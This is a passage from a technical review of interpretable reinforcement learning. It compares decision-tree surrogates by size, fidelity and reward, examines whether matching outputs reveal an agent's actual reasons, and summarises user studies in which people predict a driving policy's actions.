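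Counting stored numbers instead of leaves can also change which type of tree is smaller. Among the trees trained on the game's history, the LMUT has fewer leaves than CART, 579 compared with 700, but it could store 3.7 million numbers. CART stores about 1,400, one per leaf and one cut-off per test. In Mountain Car, a linear leaf needs only three numbers, and the LMUT is smaller by either measure, storing roughly 2,500 numbers compared with CART's 3,500.

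Two trees of different sizes can behave identically. Ringer and Tokic point out that the usual learning algorithm doesn't penalise unnecessary splits, so a test may lead to two leaves with the same action. They replace such a test with a single leaf, which shrinks the tree without changing any of its actions. Published sizes can also reflect the limit the researcher set. When Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves, even their Cart Pole tree grew far beyond the handful needed to solve the task.

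### Time and bytes as common units

Leaves and depth exist only for trees, so they can't be used to judge whether a tree is easier to read than a formula or a small neural network. Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that apply to all three. They distilled ready-made agents into 15 kinds of model: one linear model, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree (whose tests combine several features), and four sizes of small network. This produced about 35,000 policies for eight classic control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots, and 400 for four Atari games. The Atari policies took the properties of on-screen objects as input instead of raw pixels.

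A policy saved with a standard software library hides its calculations behind a single command. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote the policies as plain Python programs in which every calculation appears explicitly and runs in sequence, a step they call "unfolding". Their printed example is a linear policy for Mountain Car, which amounts to this:

```
push left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
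no push    = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
push right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
choose the action with the largest result
```

If the car is standing still near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the results are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at a speed of 0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and a comparison of three numbers. Testing enough states would show that, around this position, the policy mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving. A tree could express that with a single test on velocity.

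They measured each program's size in bytes and its average time per action over 100 episodes on the same type of processor. The rewriting made a large difference. Before it, policies of the same type had almost the same size and speed even when they had very different numbers of parameters, presumably because the library's fixed overhead was much larger than the differences between policies.

Trees ran faster than networks because the program runs only one path of a tree but every calculation in a network. A network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues conclude that no type of model is the most interpretable by both measures, and they report both throughout.

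### The trade-off with reward

To study the trade-off, Kohler and colleagues picked the policy of each type that earned the most reward in each task, then ran it for 100 new episodes. Retesting matters because the highest score among many policies is likely to be partly due to luck.

The best type of model depends on the task. In Lunar Lander, Kohler and colleagues found that simpler policies earned as much reward as more complicated ones, up to a point. A small network offered the best balance of simplicity and reward there, whether they measured simplicity in time or bytes. In Pong, a tree offered the best balance, and the policies that were hardest to read failed to solve the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise.

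Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, whose states have 20 features, and HalfCheetah, whose states have 17, but no model solved Seaquest, whose states have 180. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that readable policies are hard to find when states have many features. But their largest trees had 128 nodes by their count, and they trained only about 400 Atari policies, so a larger tree or more attempts might have solved Seaquest.

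In a model trained to predict the two measurements from properties of the task, the number of state features accounted for 81% of the importance in predicting time and 36% in predicting bytes. This is partly because a linear model or network needs extra weights for every extra feature, and extra weights take time to process. The result doesn't establish that people find policies for tasks with more features harder to understand.

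### Do the measurements agree with user studies?

Kohler and colleagues state that their method, which they applied without asking anyone to read the policies, leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies. The studies they cite are earlier work by other researchers on classifiers, in areas such as medicine and protein function. According to Kohler and colleagues, people in those studies found trees easier to understand than equation-based models and rated models of the same type differently depending on their size.

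The measurements partly reproduce this pattern. Rewritten trees of different sizes get different scores, and trees score better than networks on time. On bytes, however, some networks score better than trees, which the cited studies don't support. Kohler and colleagues justify that result by citing Lipton, who argued, without findings from users, that a compact network can be easier to grasp as a whole than a very deep tree. If a better score for trees counts as agreement with user studies and a better score for networks counts as agreement with Lipton, almost any outcome would have seemed to confirm the method.

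In a further check, networks with worse scores also took much longer to verify formally. This check compares one computer measurement with another, and covers only networks.

Operations that take a computer about the same time can also take a person very different amounts of time. In a Python program, multiplying −0.763 by a position takes about as long as checking whether the position is above zero. A person can do the check almost instantly but multiplies slowly, so time per action probably understates how much easier it is to follow a tree. Size in bytes can also be misleading, because a shorter program can be harder to read. The printed program refers to position as `s[0]`, and writing "position" instead would make it easier to read but worsen its score by making it longer. Time and bytes are useful for sorting thousands of policies, but only an experiment with readers could show how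 large a difference in either has to be before a person notices it.

### Adding a split only when it pays

Many methods control a tree's size with a fixed cap on leaves or depth. Others decide at each split whether the benefit justifies the added complexity. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) does this for trees trained directly on a task, without an agent to imitate. The tree starts as a single leaf and adds a split only when it is expected to increase the reward by enough.

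Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action. For each candidate split, the algorithm also estimates the Q-values that the two new leaves would have and how often the agent would visit them. It then calculates

```
gain = share of time in the leaf
       × (share going left  × rise in value on the left
        + share going right × rise in value on the right)
```

The rise in value is the Q-value of the new leaf's best action minus the old leaf's Q-value for the action just taken. Suppose half the states the agent visits fall in a leaf where the best action, going straight, is worth 10. A candidate split divides these states equally. In one new leaf, the best action is turning, worth 14, and in the other it is still going straight, worth 10. Weighted by how often the agent visits each leaf, the gain is 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

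Suppose instead that going straight is worth 14 on the left of a split and 6 on the right, and is the best action on both sides. The gain is 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4) = 0, so the algorithm never makes this split. A learner that fits Q-values would make it, because it removes an error of 4 in every state. This is the algorithm's main difference from the LMUT, which splits to reduce variance and so can use many leaves on differences in value that don't affect any action.

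A split's gain has to exceed a threshold, which falls by 0.01% at every step without a split and returns to its starting value after each split. Waiting for the threshold to fall gives the estimates time to settle and allows better splits to happen first.

Roth and colleagues compared their algorithm with the Pyeatt method, an earlier way of learning trees that splits a leaf when its history of Q-value changes seems to come from two different distributions. The task was to steer a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal. These are averages over ten runs:

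| Method | Nodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 | −75.73 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 |

One of the ten runs tuned for size failed to learn a good policy. The other nine averaged a reward of −18.8, so a tree with three tests and four leaves was nearly always as good as one with 20 nodes. When Roth and colleagues forced the Pyeatt method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its reward fell to about −103.

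The seven-node result may be due as much to the training schedule as to the rewards. In that setting, the threshold started at 10 million and took about 161,000 steps to fall to 1. If typical gains are around 1, the 500,000 training steps allowed time for three splits, which give seven nodes. All ten runs produced a tree of that size. With even higher starting thresholds, the reward collapsed because the tree didn't have time to grow.

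These trees aren't surrogates, so the experiment doesn't measure fidelity. The same rule could guide a mimic model if the gains were calculated from a trained agent's Q-values, though the rule would ignore differences in expected reward that don't change the action. Roth and colleagues also assume that smaller trees are easier to interpret. They cite reports that chess experts struggled to understand a chess program whose explanation was a complex tree, and research showing that people prefer simpler explanations when all else is equal.

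### Scoring fit and size together

In 2021, Liu and colleagues put fidelity and simplicity into one score, using an idea called minimum description length. Imagine that one person knows the agent's values for a set of states and wants to send them to someone who has only the states. The sender can transmit a tree that predicts the values, followed by corrections for its errors. A bigger tree takes longer to describe but needs fewer corrections, and the best tree makes the total message shortest:

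```
total cost = cost of the corrections + λ × cost of the tree
```

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much simplicity matters. The cost of the corrections is the logarithm of the average variance within the leaves, so halving the variance saves one bit. For a tree of L leaves, the cost in bits is

```
log₂[ (2L − 1)² / (L^1.5 × (L − 1)^0.5) ] + (2L − 1) × H( L / (2L − 1) )
```

plus a remainder that shrinks as the tree grows. H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, which is 1 bit when p is one half. (Liu and colleagues call L the number of splits, but 2L − 1 is the number of nodes in a tree with L leaves.) The formula looks complicated but comes to almost exactly 2L + 1. A tree with 62 leaves costs about 125 bits and one with 1,007 leaves about 2,015, so each extra leaf adds two bits.

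A split is therefore worthwhile if it saves more than 2λ bits of corrections. It has to reduce the average variance by at least 1.4% if λ is 0.01, and by at least 13% if λ is 0.1. The user still has to choose λ, but doesn't have to guess the depth and number of leaves separately.

Ordinary tree learners pick the split with the largest immediate benefit and never revise it. Liu and colleagues instead search through sequences of splits, much as a game-playing program searches through sequences of moves. The search tries promising splits more often, gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried, and commits to the one it has tried most. This takes more computation, but it can find a split that is useful only in combination with later ones.

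They also changed the tree's target to each action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the overall value of the state, so the tree doesn't use leaves to represent how good a state is regardless of the action. And they changed its inputs to the output of a separate neural network, which converts each image into a few numbers per object, such as the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar in Flappy Bird. The table gives the number of leaves, with the reduction in variance in brackets (higher is better).

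| Game | CART on raw images | CART on object features | Search on object features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1,007 (0.085) | 204 (0.082) | 62 (0.085) |
| Space Invaders | 705 (0.050) | 375 (0.052) | 76 (0.054) |
| Assault | 642 (0.048) | 315 (0.057) | 83 (0.075) |

Object features alone removed between about half and four fifths of CART's leaves, with little loss of fit in Flappy Bird and some improvement in the other two games. The search then removed at least two thirds of the remaining leaves. However, the leaf counts exclude the unreadable network that produces the features.

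### How small trees can get

Recent results range from trees that fit on a page to trees that only software can use. At the small end, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) describes trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, built to imitate a DQN that controls a house's heating. The DQN takes four inputs (the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature) and selects one of five power levels.

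Earlier methods for this kind of tree filled every level, so seven tests always gave a depth of three. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead keep splitting the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the agent's. With enough tests, these lopsided trees came closer to the agent's reward over a two-week trial than full trees with the same number of tests. A lopsided tree with seven tests has no more to read overall than a full one, but its longest path can have up to seven tests instead of three.

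Ringer and Tokic began with large trees and pruned them. Their HalfCheetah tree, capped at 1,024 leaves, earned only 56% of the agent's reward, and they suspect the cap is the reason. If so, matching the agent on some tasks takes more than 1,024 leaves, which is already far too many to memorise.

The most successful of the pruning methods tested counts how often the tree uses each node during play, removes a batch of the least used, and tests the smaller tree. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries each half separately, because a rarely used node can be crucial. Suppose the original tree earns 200, the permitted drop per round is 10, and the absolute minimum is 160. If the last accepted tree earned 175, the next must earn at least 165.

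These are some of the steps for Lunar Lander with continuous actions:

| Leaves | Reward | Share of the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves earned much more reward than the tree with 116. Pruning may have removed harmful branches, though the spreads are wide enough that some of the difference could be noise. Someone who stopped pruning at 116 leaves because the reward was falling would have missed a smaller and apparently better tree.

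The method first removes the nodes for rare situations, as long as the reward stays high enough. This is sensible for a controller, but someone looking for an agent's faults may care most about what it does in those situations.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, built much larger trees for software to check. Their agents are simulated drones that exchange messages while hunting for three targets on a grid. The main experiment uses five drones, each with its own tree. At a maximum depth of 10, the trees chose the same action as the agents in 91.2% of test states. Agreement rose to 95.4% at depth 12 and 97.9% at depth 15, where each tree had about 1,800 tests. At depth 20, each tree had about 4,200 tests and the process took 71% longer, but agreement rose only to 98.3%.

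Farooq and Iqbal chose trees of depth 15, which have about 9,000 tests for the whole team. The software estimated a 0.3% chance of a collision for the trees, and the original networks collided in 0.2% of simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal had to simulate the networks directly because the theoretical guarantee was useless. With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, it allows the networks' collision probability to exceed the trees' by up to 4.2, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot be above 1.

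Because people aren't expected to read these trees whole, the paper proposes extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes for human auditors by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. This is a practical compromise, but an auditor who reads only those paths learns nothing about the rest of the policy, and the paper doesn't test whether auditors understand the extracts.

### Freitas's objection

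Ringer and Tokic acknowledge Alex Freitas's objection, made in a 2014 position paper on classifiers, that a tree's content matters as well as its size. A larger tree with clearly understandable attributes can be easier to read than a smaller one without them. For example, a ten-leaf tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels may mean nothing to a player, while a twenty-leaf tree that tests the distance to the next pillar could make sense immediately. On every measure in the table at the start of this section, the pixel tree would score better or the two would score about the same per test.

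*What makes classification trees comprehensible* criticises the habit of equating comprehensibility with low complexity and instead studies how easily people can use a tree. *Comprehensibility of classification trees survey design validation* reports that user studies show measures based only on complexity are simplistic.

Meaningful features can also improve fidelity, because a single test on distance can replace many tests on separate coordinates. At depth 15, Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with the agents in 78.2% of states when they tested only the drones' raw observations. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised this to 89.4%, and adding features for messages and the state of the task raised it to 97.9%.

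But a new feature can also move complexity out of the tree and into its own definition. One of Farooq and Iqbal's features is how much attention a drone pays to its neighbours, which they look up in a table with 20 × 128 = 2,560 entries. A test on this feature counts as one node, the same as a test on the drone's position. (Fewer than 3% of their tests use attention, so it matters little for these particular trees.)

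The 2021 study by Liu and colleagues included an evaluation with 12 reinforcement learning practitioners. All 12 identified what the object features meant, but only four recognised what the tree built on pixels had captured. Ten preferred the tree with object features to both the pixel tree and a heat map of important pixels, partly because it had 62 leaves and the pixel tree had 1,007. The two trees also differed in their features, so it's unclear how much the smaller size helped. Participants described and ranked the explanations, but the study reports no test of whether they could predict the agent's actions.

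## Whether a close match in output shows the agent's reasons

A mimic model can give the same outputs as the agent in the same states while depending on different features, so even a perfect fidelity score doesn't show that the model reflects the agent's reasons. Here, a feature is one of the agent's reasons if changing only that feature can change the agent's Q-values or action. For example, when a tree tests the pole's angle and then pushes right, a reader naturally concludes that the agent pushes right because of the angle. The fidelity score can't confirm this, because it measures only how closely the tree's outputs match the agent's.

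### Two features that move together

Suppose a Cart Pole agent pushes right whenever the pole leans right, pushes left otherwise, and ignores everything else. Suppose also that in all its recorded play, the velocity of the pole's tip is exactly ten times the pole's angle. (Real play is messier, since a pole on its way back to upright leans one way and moves the other.) A tree learner could split this record on either feature. Both separate the agent's actions perfectly, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. Say it picks tip velocity:

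| State | Pole angle | Tip velocity | Agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.04 | 0.4 | right | right |
| Recorded | −0.02 | −0.2 | left | left |
| Recorded | 0.01 | 0.1 | right | right |
| Velocity changed alone | 0.04 | −0.4 | right | left |
| Angle changed alone | −0.04 | 0.4 | left | right |

The tree and the agent agree in every recorded state but in neither of the altered ones. Q-value error doesn't reveal the problem. If the agent values pushing right at 70 − 80 × angle, a leaf with the formula 70 − 8 × velocity predicts the same number in every recorded state. Reward doesn't reveal it either, provided angle and velocity keep the same relationship in every state the agent can reach, because identical actions lead to identical states. The tree has only one split and two leaves, so it also scores very well on size.

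Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a black box while relying on a different feature. In their example, one feature is a random number and another is an exact copy of it. The black box tests whether the copy is at least zero, and the explanation applies the same test to the original, so their outputs always match.

The mistake is harmless for predicting ordinary play, but it matters when the pole leans one way and moves the other. If a gust of wind catches a pole that leans right and swings it back to the left, the tree predicts a push to the left, but the agent pushes right. A reader of the tree would also expect the agent to fail badly if the velocity sensor broke, but the agent would carry on as before.

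In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by tracking the opponent's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that neural network agents scored well, and maps of the most important parts of the screen suggested sensible reasons for their actions. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agents couldn't catch the ball. A decision tree that tested the ball's position might have matched these agents closely in ordinary games, and most readers would have found it convincing.

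An imitator can also learn a wrong reason that the original never had, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on video of the drive can predict braking very well from the light, but it fails to brake for pedestrians on the road. The researchers reproduced the effect in Mountain Car, Pong and other tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the state. All the imitating networks had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they had lower error on the held-out data than the other networks but played worse.

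In these tasks, the imitator's wrong reasons showed up in its reward, because once it was acting, the previous action was its own rather than the expert's. Reward matching therefore offers some protection against wrong reasons, but none when the task itself keeps the features correlated, as the ordinary opponent does in Pong.

### How Liu and colleagues supported their explanations

Liu and colleagues explained their networks with rules, highlighted pixels, and a score for each feature's influence. When a node of the LMUT splits on feature f, the split contributes

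```
influence = (1 + w_f² / sum of all squared weights)
            × (variance before the split − average variance after it)
```

The weights come from the node's linear formula, and the variance is calculated over the Q-values. The average after the split counts each side in proportion to its number of Q-values. A feature's total influence is the sum of its influence at every node that splits on it.

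Suppose a split reduces the variance by 400, as in the earlier example of four Q-values. If the node splits on velocity, and its formula weights velocity by 3 and position by 4, the first bracket is 1 + 9/25 = 1.36, so the split adds 400 × 1.36 = 544 to velocity's influence.

| Task | Feature | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Velocity | 376.86 |
| | Position | 171.28 |
| Cart Pole | Pole angle | 30,541.54 |
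| | Cart velocity | 8,087.68 |
| | Cart position | 7,171.71 |
| | Pole velocity at tip | 2,953.73 |

Liu and colleagues support these scores by noting that the top feature in each task "matches the common understanding of the domains". They did not vary individual input features to see whether the network's Q-values changed in line with the scores, and they did not test the explanations on users.

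A tree's agreement with intuition is weak evidence of how the network works. People expect a pole's angle to matter when balancing it, so a tree that ranks angle first seems sensible, but the network may still work differently. In Pong, intuition would have wrongly favoured the ball.

The formula itself can also mislead. When two features are correlated, it gives the entire score to whichever one the tree happens to split on. In the invented Cart Pole example, tip velocity would get the entire score and the angle would get zero, although the agent uses only the angle. The formula also measures how much Q-values vary between states, which need not affect the choice of action. If being nearer the flag raises the values of all three Mountain Car actions equally, position gets a high score even though it doesn't change any decisions.

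The weights also depend on the features' units. Position in Mountain Car spans 1.8 units and velocity only 0.14, so velocity needs a weight about 13 times as large to have the same effect. Liu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features. If they didn't, the first bracket will tend to be close to 2 for velocity and close to 1 for position. If it were exactly 2 and 1, removing it would leave velocity with about 188 and position with 171, which are nearly equal.

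Researchers still read trees in this way. Farooq and Iqbal counted how often their drone trees split on each feature. Distance to the nearest target accounted for 18% of the splits, communication degree for 12% and distance to the boundary for 9%. They call these counts "an interpretable audit trail for controller behavior". The trees match the drones' actions closely, but the percentages reflect how the tree-learning algorithm built the trees, and a split that handles a dozen rare states counts as much as one at the top.

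Sometimes the apparent reason for an agent's behavior comes from the analyst. Al-Tamari and Kadour designed their "urgency" feature to mimic a proportional-derivative controller, a standard engineering formula that responds to both an error and its rate of change. Urgency appears in the surrogate tree because they included it in the list of features, so a split on urgency does not show that the network works like such a controller, although the network may have learned something similar.

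### Evidence from outside reinforcement learning

Researchers have directly measured agreement in reasons between language models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when researchers can learn about a closed model, available only through a company's interface, by studying an open one. They compared eleven models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, on yes-or-no questions about short passages.

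To compare predictions, the researchers measured how strongly each model favoured yes over no. To compare reasons, they deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much each deletion changed the model's preference, which they call attribution. They scored agreement between two models with r², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. The median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When they deleted single words instead, the medians were 0.719 and 0.168. Across all tests, models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

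Part of this gap comes from mixing questions with different answers. Two models that both answer correctly will agree on predictions for that reason alone. For questions whose answer is yes, median agreement was 0.498 on predictions and 0.428 on attributions, and for those whose answer is no, it was 0.407 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models got right, agreement was higher on attributions than on predictions. So agreement on attributions isn't always lower, but neither measure can substitute for the other. Action agreement has a similar weakness, since any two competent controllers will agree in states where the right action is obvious.

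Accuracy also varied widely around these averages. Qwen 2.5-14B correctly identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time otherwise. Mimic models learn by imitating their targets, but none of these surrogates did, so the figures can't be applied to decision trees.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested something slightly different, namely whether a surrogate captures what makes a network better than a simple model. For data on medical insurance costs, he compared a network, a linear model fitted to the data, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions. The scores are R², where 1 is a perfect match:

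| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Network with the true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model with the true costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with the true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate matches the network closely but predicts costs worse than a linear model that never saw the network. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear fit to the same data, so the network's advantage over the linear model must come from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses. But a drop to 0.67 is odd. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, adding a linear correction to the network's predictions would raise its score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe. The surrogate was probably not the best fit available, or the scores come from different samples.

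Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the districts with the lowest and highest incomes. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the high-income districts, because the network did badly there. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both, so the score did not reflect this change. These experiments show that the few percent a surrogate misses can contain what someone most wants explained, and the same could be true of a skilled agent. They don't identify which features either model relied on.

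Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment tested what happens when readers assume that a model uses the same features as its surrogate. They built a model that predicts whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, and deliberately made it use race and gender. It ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, the two features that law students most wanted such a model to use. They built three surrogates of the model and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one surrogate.

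| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | shown | absent | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | 98.9% | shown | shown | 10% |
| Surrogate | 97.3% | absent | absent | 70% |
| Surrogate | 98.2% | absent | shown | 88% |

Surrogates that leave out race and gender can still match the model because other features in the data are correlated with race and gender. Only about ten students saw each version, but the difference between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss as chance. The effect occurred even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations were correlational and not causal. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations, such as ones organised by race, and only one of the six trusted the model.

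Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these surrogates to mislead, so the result doesn't show how often an honest method would mislead. But someone who restricts a surrogate to features that seem sensible could produce the same effect by accident.

### Rudin's case for readable models from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people should use readable models in the first place when decisions have serious consequences. She argues that if an explanation reproduced exactly what the original model computes, nobody would need the original, so any surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, users who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it. Even a surrogate that almost always agrees with the original may use completely different features.

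Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may have used only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This is the reverse of the bail experiment, where the model used race and the surrogates did not reveal it. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

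Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She accepts that some fields might require a black box, but writes that she has not come across such a field.

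Her examples involve predictions about people and equipment, and controlling a system step by step may be harder. Liu and colleagues trained an older kind of tree without a network, and it scored −200 in Mountain Car and 20.93 in Cart Pole, about the same as random play and far below their LMUTs. This is weak evidence against her, because it comes from one slow-learning algorithm from the 1990s, and policies trained directly as trees have since done much better.

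The better reply is that many people who need an explanation have no say in how the agent was built. Liu and colleagues point out that a mimic learner often has access only to the trained network. A safety inspector assessing a controller already running in a factory can't explain its behaviour by recommending a different one. Imitating the controller may be the only way to study it. Rudin's advice is right for people choosing what to build. Her vocabulary also suits the inspector, whose tree is a summary of the agent's behaviour until someone tests the reasons it suggests.

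### A test for a given agent

Anyone who can query the agent for state labels, as DAgger requires, can also query it on altered states, which is enough to test the agent's reasons directly.

The tester first needs a claim that could turn out to be false. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in papers that used saliency maps (heat maps of the important parts of the screen). Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They tested the popular claim that agents in Breakout learn to aim the ball at a gap in the bricks. A saliency map lights up around the gap, but when they mirrored the bricks to put the gap on the other side, the bright area did not move with it. For the invented Cart Pole tree, the claim would be that reversing the tip velocity changes the agent's action and reversing the angle does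 not.

The next step is to find states where rival explanations disagree. A tester could fit several trees, each restricted to certain features. Cart Pole has four features, so there are 15 possible sets. In the invented example, the angle-only tree and the velocity-only tree both reach 100% agreement, so the record isn't enough to choose between them. A single query with the angle at 0.04 and the velocity at −0.4 refutes the velocity-only tree, because the agent pushes right. De Haan and colleagues use the same principle when they question the expert only about the states where candidate policies disagree most, and they report needing far fewer queries than DAgger.

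A full test would change one feature in each of many recorded states and compare how the agent and the tree respond. With Q-values, the tester compares the two changes in value, which are much like the attributions in the language model study. A composite feature such as urgency needs a different check, in which the tester changes the angle and the velocity but keeps urgency the same. If urgency is the reason for the agent's action, the action should not change.

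Some features act as backups for each other. Suppose an agent pushes right if either the angle or the velocity is positive. When both are positive, reversing only one won't change its action, so the tester should also change features in pairs. A grid of states, like the one Dahlin and colleagues used for Mountain Car, does this automatically. It includes states that the agent never visits, which make it a poor guide to reward but are useful for testing reasons. On a grid balanced around zero, agreement between the invented agent and its tree would fall from 100% to about 50%.

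The altered states should be ones that could really occur, since a network may respond erratically to input unlike anything in its training. This is easy in Cart Pole, because a simulator can start the pole at any angle and velocity within the limits. It is harder with images, because editing pixels can produce pictures that the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead change the state of the game and let the game redraw the screen. They also warn against changes that alter more than intended, as when moving a player changes its distance from everything else.

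If the tree and the agent respond alike to all these changes, the tree is right about which features matter to the agent and how. This does not show that the network calculates its answer in the same steps as the tree, but few readers of a tree need to know whether it does.

Sometimes the tester can watch the agent but can't feed it altered states. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, handle this case by varying the state in which each episode starts. They then check statistically which observed features could have affected the expert's next few actions, and remove the rest. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never removes a feature the expert uses, although it may keep some that the expert ignores. For the invented agent, starting the pole at many combinations of angle and velocity, chosen independently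 of each other, would quickly show that the first push depends only on the angle. If the tester has only a fixed recording in which the two features always vary together, no analysis of it can determine which one the agent uses.

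## User studies in which people predict actions

Tests on altered states can show whether a tree gives the right reasons for an agent's actions, but not whether a person who reads the tree can predict what the agent will do next. Forward simulation measures this directly by having people use an explanation to predict the action. This is easier for them than working out the agent's goal, and the right answers are easier to define. But among studies that use decision trees, some count a prediction as correct if it matches the agent's action, and others if it matches the tree's.

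### One driving policy in four formats

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) avoided the problem of fidelity by choosing an agent that was itself a small decision tree. It drove a simulated car through traffic on a three-lane highway. The policy came from a collection of 200 that people had specified for an earlier project. The tree had a depth of three, with seven questions and eight leaves, which was the largest size in the collection. Because the tree was not a copy of a network, it gave the car's actual action in every state, and any wrong prediction was the reader's mistake.

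They wrote out this policy in four formats:

- a tree diagram
- basic text, a paragraph generated from the tree with a template
- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program, made up of if-else statements in pseudocode

The 231 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and each saw only one format. They first watched a one-minute video of the car. In one version it reached a finish line, and in the other it crashed at the end, although the same policy drove the car in both. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next set of actions from five options and rated their confidence. The options included mistakes, such as keeping the same speed and hitting the car ahead. Next they received the explanation and answered the same four questions again. Finally, they completed a survey about usability and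 trust.

In the main measure, a right answer adds the person's confidence to their total and a wrong answer subtracts it. Confidence runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident").

```
score = total with the explanation − total without it
```

Suppose someone is moderately confident (0.6) about every answer in the first round and gets two right and two wrong, for a total of 0. With the explanation, they are very confident (0.8) and get three right, for a total of 3 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.6. Their score is the difference between the two totals, 1.6, on a scale from −8 to 8. The score can be positive even when accuracy doesn't improve. A person who gets three right both times but moves from slightly confident (0.4) to extremely confident (1.0) scores 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. It therefore helps that Tambwekar and Gombolay also analysed the number of right answers.

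The tree did better than either kind of text:

| Measure | Tree's lead over basic text | Tree's lead over modified text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the explanation, out of 4 | 1.14 (p < 0.01) | 1.26 (p < 0.001) |
| Right answers weighted by confidence | 0.48 (p < 0.01) | 0.57 (p < 0.001) |
| Score, from −8 to 8 | | 2.52 (p < 0.001) |

The program also outperformed the modified text by 1.41 on the score (p < 0.05). Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant difference between the tree and the program.

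All four formats describe the same policy, so they have the same reward, perfect agreement with the agent and the same seven questions. Researchers therefore can't use fidelity, reward or the number of leaves to predict which format will help people most. The formats differed in how much they helped because of their layout, which researchers usually choose after measuring the model.

The study is less informative about how much any one format helped. Participants saw the same clips twice, and every group had an explanation the second time, so some of the improvement between rounds could come from seeing the clips again. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats, because all four groups had the same practice.

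### How large the tree's advantage was

A lead of 1.26 right answers out of four would be very large, but it probably doesn't describe the average participant. Its standard error is 0.374. With about 58 people per format, a standard error that large would require individual scores to have a standard deviation of about 2. That is the maximum for scores between 0 and 4, reached only if half the people get everything right and the other half get everything wrong. More likely, the estimate comes from a regression with interaction terms and describes a particular reference group.

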